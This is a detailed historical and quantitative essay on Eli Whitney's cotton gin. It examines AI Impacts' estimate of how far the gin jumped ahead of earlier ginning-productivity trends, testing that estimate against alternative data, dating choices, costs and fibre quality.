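# Eli Whitney's cotton gin and AI Impacts' estimate of how sudden an advance it was

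## What did Whitney's gin do that earlier gins did not?

A cotton gin separates cotton fibre from its seeds. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* estimates that the gin Eli Whitney designed in 1793 put the pounds of cotton ginned per person per day about 10 to 25 years ahead of the earlier trend. AI Impacts does not consider the historical claims behind this estimate very reliable.

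AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published its page on the cotton gin in February 2020 under the heading of takeoff speed. AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and researchers disagree about how fast and smooth it will be. A sudden takeoff looks more plausible if technologies often leap ahead of their own trends than if they almost never do, so the group looked for such leaps in history. It calls them discontinuities and measures them by how many years early the progress arrived. Whitney's gin was an obvious candidate because it is reputed to have transformed an industry suddenly.

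For the history, the group relied heavily on *Inventing the Cotton Gin* (2003) by Angela Lakwete, a historian at Auburn University. The book won the Society for the History of Technology's 2004 prize for scholarly books, and the citation in *The Edelstein Prize* calls it pathbreaking. Very few historians have seriously studied the gin itself, according to *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum US South*, a poster for the American Historical Association. Other recent accounts of the machines also rely on Lakwete, so their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it looks.

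### Why cotton needs ginning

Cotton fibre clings to the seeds inside the boll, the plant's seed pod, and nobody can spin it until the seeds are out. A boll holds perhaps 30 seeds, which weigh about twice as much as the fibre around them. John Lienhard, the presenter of the University of Houston's *Ginning Cotton*, once took twenty seconds to work a single seed loose by hand. A 500-pound bale of fibre leaves behind some five million seeds, so at that pace one bale would take roughly 13 years to clean. A practised worker was surely faster. Mangialardi and Anthony's *Cotton Saw Gin Stand Developments* puts hand picking at about a pound of fibre in a long day, which works out at 500 days for a bale, still far too much labour for a bulk commodity.

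How hard it is to separate the fibre from the seed depends on the type of cotton. Long-staple cotton, of which Sea Island is the famous variety, has long fibres and a smooth black seed that comes away easily, but in North America it grew only in a narrow coastal belt. Short-staple cotton, also called upland or green-seed cotton, has a fuzzy seed that holds on to the fibre. It grows across a much larger part of the South, as the historian Ariel Ron explains in Commonplace's *How Eli Whitney Single-handedly Started the Civil War* (2025). A cheap way to clean short-staple cotton therefore had a far bigger potential market than a better way to clean Sea Island cotton. Historians dispute how well older machines already cleaned short-staple cotton.

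### The roller gins

The first method was bare fingers. It took no equipment and no capital, only time.

The single-roller gin used a thin rod to remove seeds that workers had previously pinched out with thumb and finger. A worker laid the cotton on a flat slab and rolled the rod over it, holding both ends, which squeezed the seeds out in front. The job took strength and skill. The earliest evidence for the tool is a fifth-century Buddhist painting. Lakwete, whom AI Impacts quotes, thinks the tool may go back to prehistory and that archaeologists may have missed it. Lienhard states as fact that it dates to the late Stone Age, which the evidence doesn't establish.

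Ginners in medieval India and China improved on the single-roller gin by using a pair of rollers turned by a crank, like the wringer on an old washing machine. The rollers grip the fibre and draw it through a gap too narrow for the seed, which drops off on the side where the worker feeds in the cotton. The Indian version, the churka, was in wide use in North America by 1750, according to Hughs, Holt and colleagues in *Development of the Cotton Gin*. It took less strength and dexterity than the single roller, though the worker had to keep one hand on the crank instead of the cotton. How much faster it was is uncertain. Hughs and colleagues give it five times the speed of the single-roller gin, while Mangialardi and Anthony give it five times the output of bare fingers. These estimates agree only if the single-roller gin was no faster than fingers.

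The foot gin added a treadle and a flywheel. The ginner's legs now turned the rollers and both hands were free to feed them. This was the machine that most American planters used when Whitney came south, and its cost lay mainly in people. Treadling took strong men, and it could injure them seriously if they worked too hard for too long. It also took practice: good foot ginners, in Lakwete's words, were "the most valuable men a planter owned or hired". (The verb "owned" is literal. Enslaved people did much of the work on cotton plantations, ginning included.)

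Barrel gins did away with treadling. They had several pairs of rollers on one machine, turned by oxen, a water wheel or a windmill. Each pair still needed its own person to feed it, so a barrel gin needed about as many ginners as before, and each ginner produced only slightly more. Barrel gins were also dangerous, because nobody could stop an ox team or a water wheel quickly when a hand went into the rollers. Large merchants bought them, but most planters did not.

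Feeding the rollers limited output, and in 1788 Joseph Eve, an inventor born in Philadelphia, addressed this with a roller gin that had a mechanical feeder and could be driven by animals, wind or water. It produced more fibre than before, of the same quality, and needed "only the most ordinary" workers to run it. But by Lakwete's account it cost more than a foot gin, needed water or a windmill, and shook so badly that it had to stand in a reinforced building. It was also notoriously finicky. AI Impacts at one point lists Eve's gin as a kind of barrel gin and counts it among the dangerous machines, but Lakwete distinguishes the two, and the injuries in the passage AI Impacts quotes happened on barrel gins.

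Five years before Whitney's gin, a planter with enough capital could already buy a gin that needed neither a skilled operator nor human power. Most planters lacked a cheaper replacement for the foot gin.

### Wire teeth and a grate

Whitney left Yale in 1792 to work as a tutor in the South but ended up on Catharine Greene's plantation near Savannah, Georgia. In *The Memorial of Eli Whitney*, an 1812 petition to Congress, he recalled Georgia planters telling him that green-seed cotton would do well inland if anyone could find a cheap and quick way to clean it. He had a working design within months. Later stories credited the idea to Greene or to an enslaved man named Sam, but Lienhard considers both stories apocryphal.

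Whitney's gin used wire teeth instead of rollers. He hammered rows of them into a wooden cylinder and set the cylinder against a metal plate with narrow slits. As the cylinder turned, the teeth caught raw cotton from a hopper and dragged the fibre through the slits. The seeds were too big to fit through and sheared off. On the far side, a second cylinder, fitted with brushes and turning the opposite way, swept the fibre from the teeth.

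Roller gins and toothed gins both hold back the seed with an opening too small for it, but they grip the fibre differently. Rollers pinch it off in bundles, only as fast as a person or device can feed cotton into the gap, and the fibres keep their length and natural arrangement. Teeth reach into a loose mass of cotton and tear out whatever they catch. This let one worker gin much more cotton, because it didn't have to be fed in carefully, but it also left the fibre in worse condition.

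In his *Cotton gin petition*, sent to Thomas Jefferson, then Secretary of State, on 20 June 1793, Whitney correctly described his machine as working "upon different principles" from any earlier gin. He also promised that two people would do the work of a hundred if horses or water turned the machine, which Ron considers an exaggeration. Horse or water power was optional. In a letter that November, which PBS quotes, Whitney told Jefferson that the model was turned by hand and took one man's strength to keep going. The patent followed on 14 March 1794.

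According to Mangialardi and Anthony, the 1794 machine worked in batches. It had no outlet for the cleaned seeds, so the ginner had to stop after each load and take them out by hand. Popular accounts rarely mention this limitation.

### The copies

Whitney went into business with Phineas Miller, who managed Greene's plantation, and the partners charged so much for ginning that they drove customers away. The machine was simple enough for a competent mechanic to build from a sketch. In the summer of 1795 Daniel Clark, a wealthy planter in Mississippi, built one from drawings by a traveller who had seen one of Whitney's gins in Georgia, and it was running by September. Clark's gin and many others infringed Whitney's patent.

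Some of the copyists also changed the design. In 1796 Hodgen Holmes of Augusta, Georgia, patented a gin that replaced Whitney's wires with fine-toothed circular saws on a metal shaft. He called it the saw gin, a name that now covers all toothed gins descended from Whitney's design. Saws lasted longer than wires, and a ginner could space them as needed and replace them one at a time. Holmes's machine also let the cleaned seeds fall out at the bottom, which made ginning continuous. Holmes may not have been the first to use saws. The historian John Hebron Moore describes Clark's 1795 machine as a saw gin, though he could be using the term loosely.

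The courts took years to consider whether Holmes's saw gin was a new machine or a refinement of Whitney's. Whitney lost an early suit because the law then applied only to people who both made and used a patented machine, and Congress did not change that until 1800. He got no ruling on the merits until 1807, when thirteen of the patent's fourteen years had passed. Judge Johnson then found that Holmes's saws were only "a more convenient mode of making the same thing". He held to that view in the Georgia circuit court's *Whitney v. Carter* (1810), where the jury awarded Whitney $1,500. The other judge, Stevens, was less sure, and thought the new teeth were a real improvement that diminished the merit of Whitney's invention. Stevens seems to have been right about the engineering, since modern saw gins still follow Holmes's basic principle.

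The physical record is also muddled. Fire destroyed Whitney's original patent in 1836, and the model that later replaced it has saw teeth, a substitution Lienhard describes as Whitney's heirs rewriting history. This matters for measuring how large an advance the gin was, because the machine that spread across the South, and that later observers timed, was mostly not the one Whitney patented.

### More fibre, of lower quality

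Whitney told Jefferson that his gin gave cleaner cotton, with fewer broken seeds, and that people said it was worth more. He may well have been right about the seeds, since roller gins did crack them and someone had to pick out the fragments before shipping. But spinners cared at least as much about the length of the fibre, and the toothed gin tore fibres that rollers would have left whole. Short, torn fibres are harder to spin into yarn, and merchants and manufacturers complained. Lakwete concludes that the gin "destroyed the very qualities that textile makers had valued".

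Lienhard thinks saws are much gentler than wires, but *On Cotton Gin's 211th Anniversary, World Market Demands Gentler Touch* (Comis, 2005) reports that both types of gin break fibres and so are less suited to finer textiles. Manufacturers learned to work with the shorter fibres. Saw gins eventually took over upland cotton, while growers of Sea Island cotton kept using rollers to protect its long fibres.

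The new machine was not safe either. AI Impacts mentions injuries only for foot and barrel gins, but the Eli Whitney Museum's *The Cotton Gin and Its Legacies* describes enslaved workers tending later gins that had many hazardous moving parts, in air so thick with lint that it damaged their lungs.

### The popular story

The gin is best known for its consequences. In the usual account, cotton was a marginal crop until Whitney made it profitable. Planters then planted as much cotton as they could and bought more enslaved people to grow and pick it, slavery became too profitable to give up, and the country went to war over it. The National Archives' *Patent for Cotton Gin (1794)* gives much the same account and names the growth of slavery as the gin's most significant effect. The number of enslaved people in the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860, according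 to census figures in Prologue Magazine, but it is less clear how much of that growth the gin caused. A reviewer of Lakwete's *Inventing the Cotton Gin* found the same Whitney story in all five American history textbooks they checked, and admitted to having repeated it in countless lectures before the book changed their mind.

Much of the story began as a legal argument. Miller needed sympathy for a patent holder whose patent much of the South was ignoring, so he argued, in court and outside it, that cotton could never have succeeded across much of the region without Whitney. Johnson made a similar argument in the 1807 opinion, writing that the whole interior of the South had been "languishing" until the gin "set the whole country in active motion". Stevens pointed out three years later that the defendant in the 1807 case had offered no evidence.

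## How large was the jump in cotton ginned per person?

AI Impacts' estimate depends on a few figures for how much cotton one person could gin in a day, whereas most judgements of Whitney's gin are based on what happened to the South afterwards.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump in technology by how many years earlier it came than the old rate of progress would predict. In its example, a technology had been improving by two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago, and a new model now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but only five have passed, so the new model is a discontinuity of 95 years. A jump of more than ten years counts as a moderate discontinuity, and one of 100 years or more counts as a large one.

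Because of the subtraction, the method counts no discontinuity if nothing improves for a century and then a century's worth of progress comes all at once. The technology is then back where its trend would have put it.

Many technologies improve by a steady percentage each year rather than a steady amount. For these, the years of progress equal ln(new output ÷ old output) ÷ growth rate, where ln is the natural logarithm. A researcher decides which stretch of history counts as the current trend and whether that trend is linear or exponential. The growth rate then comes from the first and last points of that stretch rather than from a line of best fit. For cotton, the choice of stretch affects the result more than anything else in the calculation.

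### From 125 pounds to 333

AI Impacts' summary spreadsheet lists three eighteenth-century figures for pounds of cotton ginned per person-day: 32.5 in 1747 for the foot gin, 125 in 1788 for Eve's gin, and 333 in 1795 for an improved copy of Whitney's gin.

1. Growth from 1747 to 1788 was ln(125 ÷ 32.5) ÷ 41 = 0.0329, or about 3.3% a year.
2. The step from 125 to 333 pounds was worth ln(333 ÷ 125) ÷ 0.0329 = 29.8 years of growth at that rate.
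3. Seven years had passed since 1788, and 29.8 − 7 leaves about 23 years.

In other words, if gins had kept improving at the earlier rate, they would have reached 333 pounds in about 1818.

However, this calculation uses someone else's copy of Whitney's gin. AI Impacts has no figure it trusts for the gin Whitney built in 1793, so it makes a high and a low estimate. The high estimate assumes the original was as good as the copy. The step is then still worth 29.8 years of progress but took only five, which leaves a jump of 25 years. The low estimate assumes the original made half the gain in pounds and its copyists made the rest. The original would then have ginned 229 pounds per person-day, worth 18.4 years of progress, or 13 after subtracting the five. On that assumption, the copy's further step falls just short of ten years and no longer counts. AI Impacts thinks Whitney's machine was probably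 at least as good as the low estimate, so it gives a range of 10 to 25 years.

No measurement supports the assumption of one half. Whitney's lawyers would have said it was far too low. In *Whitney v. Carter*, they argued that experiments on his model in front of the jury showed no benefit from saws over wires, according to court reports in Olmsted's *Memoir of Eli Whitney, Esq* (1846), an early biography. But they were defending his patent, and one of the two judges disagreed with them. Stopping the original to clear out the seeds must also have reduced its output, though nobody knows by how much.

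### The thousand-year jumps of 1747 and 1788

People have ginned cotton for thousands of years, but AI Impacts starts the trend in 1747 because two much larger jumps came before Whitney's gin. On the same measure, it finds that the foot gin and Eve's gin were each at least a thousand years ahead of trend. AI Impacts treats a single discontinuity as a one-off, but after two in a row it assumes that a faster period of growth has begun and starts a new trend. It therefore compares Whitney's gin with the rapid progress of the forty years before it.

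The thousand-year figures come mostly from dividing by a very small growth rate. The earliest entry in the summary is one pound per person-day in 4000 BC, about what a person can do with bare fingers. AI Impacts estimates that output grew around 0.05% a year from then until the foot gin, which doubles it in about 1,400 years. At that rate, any gin twice as productive as the last one counts as a thousand-year jump unless it took several centuries to arrive. Eve's gin was nearly four times as productive as the foot gin and came 41 years later.

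A lack of records could also make a slow climb look like a leap in 1747. The churka, the older crank-turned roller gin, made up to five pounds of lint (cleaned fibre) a day, according to *Roller Ginning*, by Armijo, Whitelock and colleagues. Ginners may have gradually improved on that for generations before anyone recorded a figure for the foot gin. There are hints of lost machines. Robert Handy's *The Cotton Plant* (1896), a bulletin of the US Department of Agriculture, mentions a French planter in Louisiana named Dubreuil who is said to have invented a gin by 1742, but no description of it survives.

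AI Impacts is unsure whether either jump was real. Its method excludes any point where earlier data are probably missing, since such a point would look like a jump even if progress had been gradual, and its summary lists only Whitney's gin under cotton. That is sensible, but AI Impacts also measures Whitney's gin against a trend based entirely on the same two records, from 1747 and 1788. If they are too poorly documented to count as jumps, they are also a weak basis for a growth rate.

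### What other assumptions give

The figures below are this report's calculations, not AI Impacts' results. Each row changes only the assumption named. Rows marked 1793 are for Whitney's original gin, and rows marked 1795 are for the improved copy.

| Assumption | Output (lb per person-day) | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Linear growth from 1747 to 1788 | 333 in 1795 | 85 |
| One exponential trend from 1 lb in 4000 BC to 1788 | 333 in 1795 | about 1,170 |
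| The same long trend, with Eve's gin left out | 333 in 1795 | about 3,800 |
| Foot gin at 25 lb in 1747, not 32.5 | 333 in 1795 | 18 |
| Foot gin at 32.5 lb in 1772, not 1747 | 333 in 1795 | about 5 |
| Original made half the gain, taken logarithmically | 204 in 1793 | 9.9 |
| Whitney's own claim | 1,250 in 1793 | about 65 |

The linear result is the most awkward for AI Impacts, because two points are not enough to tell whether growth was linear or exponential. A straight line from 32.5 to 125 pounds rises by about 2.26 pounds a year, and at that rate the next 208 pounds would have taken 92 years. AI Impacts leans towards exponential growth in doubtful cases. In its summary, it gives the exponential a weight of 0.7 here and reports blended results of 42 years using an arithmetic average and 34 using a geometric one. Both blended results are well above the 10-to-25-year range in its conclusion,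 though they are for the 1795 copy.

AI Impacts' lower figure of 13 years mixes two scales by treating progress as exponential but splitting the gain between Whitney and his copyists in plain pounds. Splitting the gain on the exponential scale gives Whitney's original gin 204 pounds per person-day. This is the row at 9.9 years, just under the threshold for a discontinuity of any kind. No evidence supports either split, and the difference is only 25 pounds a day.

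Eve's gin also has a large effect on the estimate. AI Impacts counts it because it tracks the best gin known at each date, even though most planters never owned one. Without Eve's gin, there is no recent trend, so Whitney's gin is compared with five thousand years of very slow growth, and the jump equals thousands of years of progress at that rate.

### Where the figures come from

AI Impacts collected claims about how much cotton various gins could process, many of them from Lakwete's book. Most are second-hand or third-hand, and they describe vague observations from the 1700s, not timed trials. To show how unreliable the claims are, AI Impacts mentions a man named Barclay, whom some accounts describe as a slave and another as a plantation owner.

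AI Impacts dates each figure by when somebody reported it, because invention dates are hard to find and gins probably improved a good deal between one named invention and the next. A report from 1788 may therefore describe an older machine. Some dating errors hardly matter. Handy dates Eve's gin to 1790, and moving the 125-pound record to that year raises the improved copy's lead from 23 years to 26. The date of the foot gin matters much more. An encyclopedia article, *Cotton Gin*, dates the treadle to between 1772 and 1790. If foot gins first reached 32.5 pounds in 1772, output was growing by more than 8% a year before Whitney, and the improved copy was only about five years ahead. A genuine report from 1747 would show that the encyclopedia's date is too late, but any date after about 1765 would put the copy less than ten years ahead.

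AI Impacts then sorted the claims into credible and not credible and used only the credible ones. It calls the sorting fairly ambiguous and says it wouldn't be surprised if some of the claims it accepted were wrong and some it rejected were right. The most important rejection is Whitney's own figure. Lakwete reports his estimate that two people on the new gin could match a hundred foot ginners averaging 25 pounds each, which makes 2,500 pounds a day, or 1,250 per person. AI Impacts rejects it because reports of slightly later gins don't reach 400. Rejecting a high figure because it doesn't fit the others is somewhat circular when the question is whether the gin departed from the trend. But the rejection looks right, because the later machines were improvements on Whitney's and it is hard to see why they would have managed less than a third as much.

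Counting output per person also ignores power from other sources. The foot gin needed human power and Eve's did not, so some of the growth between 1747 and 1788 came from replacing people as a source of power. Outside power may also explain part of the 333 pounds, since Handy dates the first water-powered saw gin to 1795, the year of that record, when James Kincaid built one in Fairfield County, South Carolina. The net effect on the estimate could go either way, because outside power in Eve's gin steepens the earlier trend and makes Whitney's advance look smaller, while outside power in the 1795 machine would make it look bigger.

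Finally, "pounds of cotton ginned" can mean the seed cotton put into the gin or the lint that comes out. Ginning 300 pounds of seed cotton yields only about 100 pounds of lint, because the seeds make up the rest. If the 333 pounds were seed cotton and Eve's 125 were lint, the improved copy made only 111 pounds of lint per person-day, less than Eve's gin.

### Fifty pounds a day

The most familiar figure for Whitney's gin is much lower than any of these records. The National Archives and Prologue Magazine both say a single gin could produce up to fifty pounds of cleaned cotton a day, and Dewey (2023), in *Cotton gin and US patent legislation*, attributes the number to Whitney's own calculation for a hand-cranked machine. Fifty pounds is less than half of what AI Impacts records for Eve's gin, and it is below the peak of more than a hundred pounds of fibre a day that *Cotton Gin* reports for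 the improved roller gins of the time. If Whitney's gin cleaned fifty pounds per person-day, it set no record, so there was no discontinuity.

The figure of fifty pounds a day goes back at least to Whitney's letter to Jefferson, which PBS's *Eli Whitney's cotton gin* dates to 24 November 1793. Olmsted prints a longer extract. Whitney described fifty pounds as the "stated task" of one Black worker, and specified that he meant green-seed cotton, weighed after the seeds were removed. The figure is therefore the amount of lint one person was assigned to produce in a day, though popular accounts misreport it as the most one machine could produce.

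Two details in Whitney's letter could change the figure, one lowering it and the other raising it. Whitney didn't make clear whether the man who turned the machine also fed in the cotton. If a second person fed it, and the 50 pounds was their joint output, they ginned 25 pounds each, no better than a foot gin. Whitney also wrote that this machine was no more than a third of the size he could conveniently build. If output rose in proportion to size and one worker could still run the larger gin, it would have ginned 150 pounds per person-day, close to the 147 pounds already expected by 1793 from the trend between the foot gin and Eve's gin.

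Whitney's other statements from that year are ratios. In September he told his father, in a letter printed in *Correspondence of Eli Whitney*, that one man with the hand-turned gin could clean ten times as much cotton as by any earlier method, and that one man with a horse could do more than fifty men with the old machines. His June petition made nearly the same claim for horse or water power, saying two people could do the work of a hundred. Neither document gives a weight, so converting the ratios to pounds requires knowing how much an old gin produced. The 1,250-pound figure is based on 25 pounds for each foot ginner.

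That baseline of 25 pounds a day conflicts with the letter to Jefferson. A tenfold gain would give 250 pounds a day, five times the task that Whitney reported ten weeks later for what was apparently the same machine. The two letters agree if the old methods yielded about five pounds a day, the upper limit that Armijo and colleagues give for the churka. With that lower baseline, the output implied by the fiftyfold claim for a horse- or water-driven gin also falls, to 250 pounds per person-day. That figure is plausible. It lies between Eve's 125 and the copy's 333, and would put Whitney's gin 16 years ahead of trend, within AI Impacts' range.

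This is only a guess at what Whitney had in mind. He compared his machine with the gins "now in common use", which by Lakwete's account were foot gins. But he was writing about green-seed cotton, and a foot ginner may have cleaned much less of it in a day than of Sea Island cotton. AI Impacts' measure combines all types of cotton, so its roller-gin records could be for cotton that was easy to clean and its saw-gin record for cotton that was hard to clean. In that case, Whitney's advance on short-staple cotton was larger than the 23-year figure suggests. He also had reasons to choose a weak comparison, since he was seeking a patent and reassuring his father about his prospects.

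### Why the jump was not robust

AI Impacts had a researcher judge whether each discontinuity that passed the ten-year threshold was also a clear departure from an established trend, and it calls those that were "robust". Whitney's gin was not judged robust, and the summary gives the reason as "small, sparse, noisy".

The sparseness of the data is probably the most serious of the three faults. There are only two earlier points, the fewest the method accepts, and a curve with two adjustable numbers will always pass exactly through both. With no scatter around the trend, nobody can tell whether a new point is surprisingly high or within the ordinary spread of such reports. The noise is easier to see. The figures for Whitney's original machine range from 50 to 1,250 pounds per person-day, a factor of 25, while the estimated jump from Eve's gin to the improved copy is a factor of 2.7.

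## Did the gin make cotton much cheaper to process?

A planter choosing a gin in the 1790s cared about the cost of turning a crop into something a merchant would buy. Pounds ginned per person-day captures only part of that. AI Impacts notes that a gin on which two people clean 200 pounds a day is better than one on which one person cleans 100, because the planter buys one machine instead of two, yet both clean 100 pounds per person-day. It was more interested in the cost per value of cotton ginned, the full cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton. It had no data series for this, so it started from its labour figures, which put Whitney's gin 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, and asked how the missing costs would change that estimate.

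### The missing costs

Eve's gin, the best machine before Whitney's, was expensive, so its 125 pounds per person-day makes it look more useful than it was. Correcting for this enlarges Whitney's advance. If the purchase cost made Eve's gin worth no more than a cheap gin with three-quarters of its output, the improved copy of Whitney's gin would have been 42 years ahead of trend in 1795 instead of 23. Counting the cost of the outside power that drove Eve's gin would also enlarge the advance, though by less if water drove the 1795 copy too.

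Foot gins needed skilled ginners, whereas nearly anyone could run a saw gin in its early decades, according to Sam Bisno's *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum US South* (2026). AI Impacts counts this in Whitney's favour, but its trend starts with the foot gin, so reducing the foot gin's output to account for skill makes progress before Whitney look faster. Reducing it by a quarter cuts the copy's lead from 23 years to 18. Accounting for skill helps Whitney's case only if Eve's gin is left out of the comparison, as it was in practice for planters who couldn't afford one. The same applies to injuries on foot gins, which AI Impacts also counts in Whitney's favour.

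Whitney's gin looks like a smaller advance when fibre quality is taken into account. Armijo and colleagues report that even today, upland cotton from a roller gin averages about a sixteenth of an inch longer than the same cotton from a saw gin, and mills pay 6 to 12 cents a pound more for it. A lower fibre price reduces the value of the whole crop, which also has to cover the costs of planting and picking, while the gin saves only on ginning. A modest discount could therefore cancel a large saving in ginning labour.

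Counting the access it gave to short-staple cotton makes Whitney's advance larger, perhaps much larger. AI Impacts doubts that this benefit came at once, since cotton users presumably needed time to adapt to a new material. It thinks the adjustments together probably make the advance larger, but it isn't sure that they outweigh the loss of quality.

AI Impacts leaves out the fee that Whitney and Miller charged planters. The fee was two-fifths of the profit, payable in cotton, according to DocsTeach's *Eli Whitney's Request to Renew his Cotton Gin Patent*. It moved money from planters to the patent holders and did not make the gin more expensive to run. But a planter who paid it kept much less of the saving than one who built an illegal copy.

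### How quickly planters switched

Planters' choices are indirect evidence of cost, since planters had a strong incentive to adopt a much cheaper method. John Hebron Moore, whom AI Impacts quotes, writes that demand for saw gins was so great that local mechanics became full-time gin makers, and that almost every plantation had a saw gin by 1800. AI Impacts infers from this that most plantations had a new gin within five years.

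Moore was writing about Mississippi, however. The economic historians Olmstead and Rhode (2008), in *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*, explain that planters in the lower Mississippi Valley mostly grew Creole cotton, whose smooth seeds a roller gin could remove. Because the older machines already worked there, the rush for saw gins is better evidence of a real cost advantage than a rush in inland Georgia would be, although some Mississippi planters may have wanted the gin so that they could switch to green-seed cotton.

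However, Lakwete reports that foot gins remained in use until the mid-1860s, and AI Impacts infers that Whitney's gin wasn't radically better for everyone. That inference is reasonable, but some of the people who kept using foot gins may have been Sea Island growers protecting their long fibres, and a farmer with a small crop and a working foot gin had little reason to replace it.

Old methods can also survive alongside much better ones. In an 1879 report on gin trials in India, which AI Impacts examined, Forbes Watson said he had read of people in some districts still picking out seeds by hand about twenty years earlier, though India had known the churka for centuries. AI Impacts concludes that the persistence of hand picking reveals little about Whitney's gin, but it does suggest that the foot gin's long survival reveals little either.

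### Cotton production before and after 1793

AI Impacts finds that cotton output did not grow faster once the gin arrived, as it should have if slow ginning had been limiting production. Output was already rising quickly and continued on a similar path. Exports from the 1780s fit the same curve if one ignores an oddly low figure for 1790.

The production figures probably come from Lewis Gray's history of southern agriculture. Macmillan's *Growth of Cotton Production in the United States, 1790–1830* reprints Gray's numbers in bales. The last two columns below are calculated from them.

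| Year | Bales | Pounds, at about 478.5 per bale | Yearly growth since previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 3,135 | 1.5 million | – |
| 1795 | 16,719 | 8 million | 40% |
| 1800 | 73,145 | 35 million | 34% |
| 1805 | 146,290 | 70 million | 15% |
| 1810 | 177,638 | 85 million | 4% |

The exact-looking bale counts are probably estimates, because each is a round number of pounds divided by the same bale weight. There is also no entry between 1790 and 1795, so the period of fastest growth includes three years before the gin and two years after it.

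Separating the two requires a figure for 1793, and sources differ. The National Cotton Council's *Cotton The Perennial Patriot* puts the 1789 crop at one million pounds, and FSCJ's *The Creation of the Cotton Kingdom*, a college textbook chapter, puts the 1793 crop at about five million. On those figures, production grew about 50% a year before the gin and 32% a year from then until 1800. But the Bill of Rights Institute's *Eli Whitney and the Cotton Gin* starts from a crop of two million pounds. If that was the 1793 crop, growth jumped from 19% a year to 51%, and the popular story looks right. The Institute also reports that exports rose from under 150,000 pounds before the gin to more than 18 million by the turn of the century, but the size of that increase depends heavily on which early year is used. AI Impacts did not vet its figures, though it expects them to be roughly correct because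 they are fairly consistent.

Growth might have stalled without the gin, so even a perfectly smooth curve would not show that the gin mattered little. According to FSCJ, nearly all of the 1793 crop came from South Carolina's Sea Islands. Planters tried repeatedly to grow Sea Island cotton away from the coast and mostly failed. Once the coastal land was full, growth had to come from elsewhere, and the gin may have kept the curve from flattening. AI Impacts allows that other bottlenecks or delays could have hidden the gin's effect, but it does not discuss the possibility that growth would have stalled without the gin.

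Ariel Ron, in Commonplace, thinks demand from Britain's mechanised mills drove the expansion far more than any method of ginning. He points out that the United States was already Britain's largest supplier by 1802, before the gin had time to make much difference. That is hard to reconcile with Moore's account, in which almost every plantation had a gin by 1800. A better argument for Ron's view is that inland planters could also grow Creole cotton, which sold for more than green-seed cotton and spread eastward from the Gulf. But Creole cotton was hard to pick, and nobody knows whether it could have supplied Britain on the same scale.

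### Could roller gins clean short-staple cotton?

The size of the saving depends mostly on how planters cleaned short-staple cotton before Whitney. In the traditional account, they did it by hand. Chronicles of America calls the churka "entirely useless" for green-seed cotton and says the quickest worker could clean only a pound or two of lint a day. The National Archives describes Whitney's gin as the first to clean short-staple cotton. *The Disaster of Innovation*, a teaching article, also assumes that workers had picked out the seeds by hand, and it credits the gin with dramatically lowering the cost of cotton fibre. According to Lakwete, however, most planters already used foot gins on short-staple cotton as well as on Sea Island.

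The two accounts imply very different savings. The table converts daily outputs into the work needed to clean 100 pounds of lint, assuming that all the outputs are weights of lint.

| Method | Pounds per person-day | Person-days per 100 lb |
|---|---|---|
| Bare fingers | 1 | 100 |
| Churka | 5 | 20 |
| Foot gin, by Whitney's baseline | 25 | 4 |
| Whitney's gin, by his 1793 letter to Jefferson | 50 | 2 |
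| Improved copy, 1795 | 333 | 0.3 |

Either version of the new gin saved at least 98 days of work per 100 pounds of cotton compared with bare fingers, and between two and four days compared with a foot gin. If fingers were still the best method in 1793, there had been no earlier progress on short-staple cotton, so there is no limit to how many years ahead of trend the gin was.

Whitney's 1812 memorial to Congress, which DocsTeach reproduces, can be quoted on both sides. In it, he said green-seed cotton had been worth less than the cost of cleaning it, which is the closest thing to a direct statement about cost per value. But he also valued a man's labour at twenty cents a day. At that wage, cleaning a pound by hand cost about twenty cents, while a foot gin producing 25 pounds a day did it for less than one cent. His statement is therefore believable only if foot gins were far slower than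 that on green-seed cotton. He was also asking for a new patent term, and his claim about how many men's work one man could do with the gin had grown from fifty in 1793 to a thousand in 1812.

Whitney's original petition compared his machine with the gins in common use. This may mean that planters already had a gin for green-seed cotton, since otherwise a comparison with cleaning by hand would have been more impressive and just as accurate. It is only a hint, because the petition doesn't specify the type of cotton.

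Later sources tend to support Lakwete. Hughs and colleagues state that the churka ginned both upland and Sea Island cotton. Ron, who relies on Lakwete for the gin's history, writes that some farmers around Charleston used Eve's gin on short-staple cotton in the early 1800s.

A report of a roller gin cleaning upland cotton might describe cotton with smooth seeds, which was easier to clean. Some upland plants bear smooth black seeds, as Olmstead and Rhode explain, and planters could in principle have grown an upland crop that didn't need a saw gin. That crop would have yielded less lint. In one test, plants grown from smooth seeds gave 28% lint, against 40% for plants from fuzzy seeds.

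Lakwete specifies cotton with fuzzy seeds, and is probably right that planters put it through foot gins, but this doesn't establish how fast the work went. If a foot ginner managed five pounds a day, Lakwete would still be right that planters used gins, and the work would have been slow enough for Whitney's machine to transform the business.

### Lakwete's case for continuity

Lakwete also argues more broadly that continuity "marked the history of cotton and the gin in America", and that the gin did not divide southern history into a stagnant period and a prosperous one. Britain's textile industry had expanded from the sixteenth century to the eighteenth without any change in how gins worked. Cotton growers kept up by planting more land and new varieties, and roller gins supplied enough fibre of the quality spinners wanted. For about two decades after 1794, makers of roller gins and saw gins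 competed for the short-staple market.

Yet she also calls Whitney's gin "as unexpected as it was unprecedented" and says that it filled a vacuum. The two statements can both be true if the gin was a new machine in an industry that was already growing. AI Impacts cites her as evidence against a sudden, large drop in cost, but concedes that she may mean something different by continuity. This matters because an industry can grow steadily while one of its costs falls sharply.

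Reviewers praised *Inventing the Cotton Gin*. John Majewski, who reviewed it for the Business History Review in 2004, gave up the textbook story after reading it. The bookseller Fishpond reprints praise from more than a dozen other reviews, including one by William Phillips for EH.Net, which recommends the book as a clear example of an innovation that did not simply replace far inferior methods. Fishpond uses these extracts to sell the book, so their lack of criticism means little. The citation in *The Edelstein Prize* reports Lakwete's view that ginning was not the bottleneck, but adds that the new gin "certainly" sped up both processing and the short-staple market.

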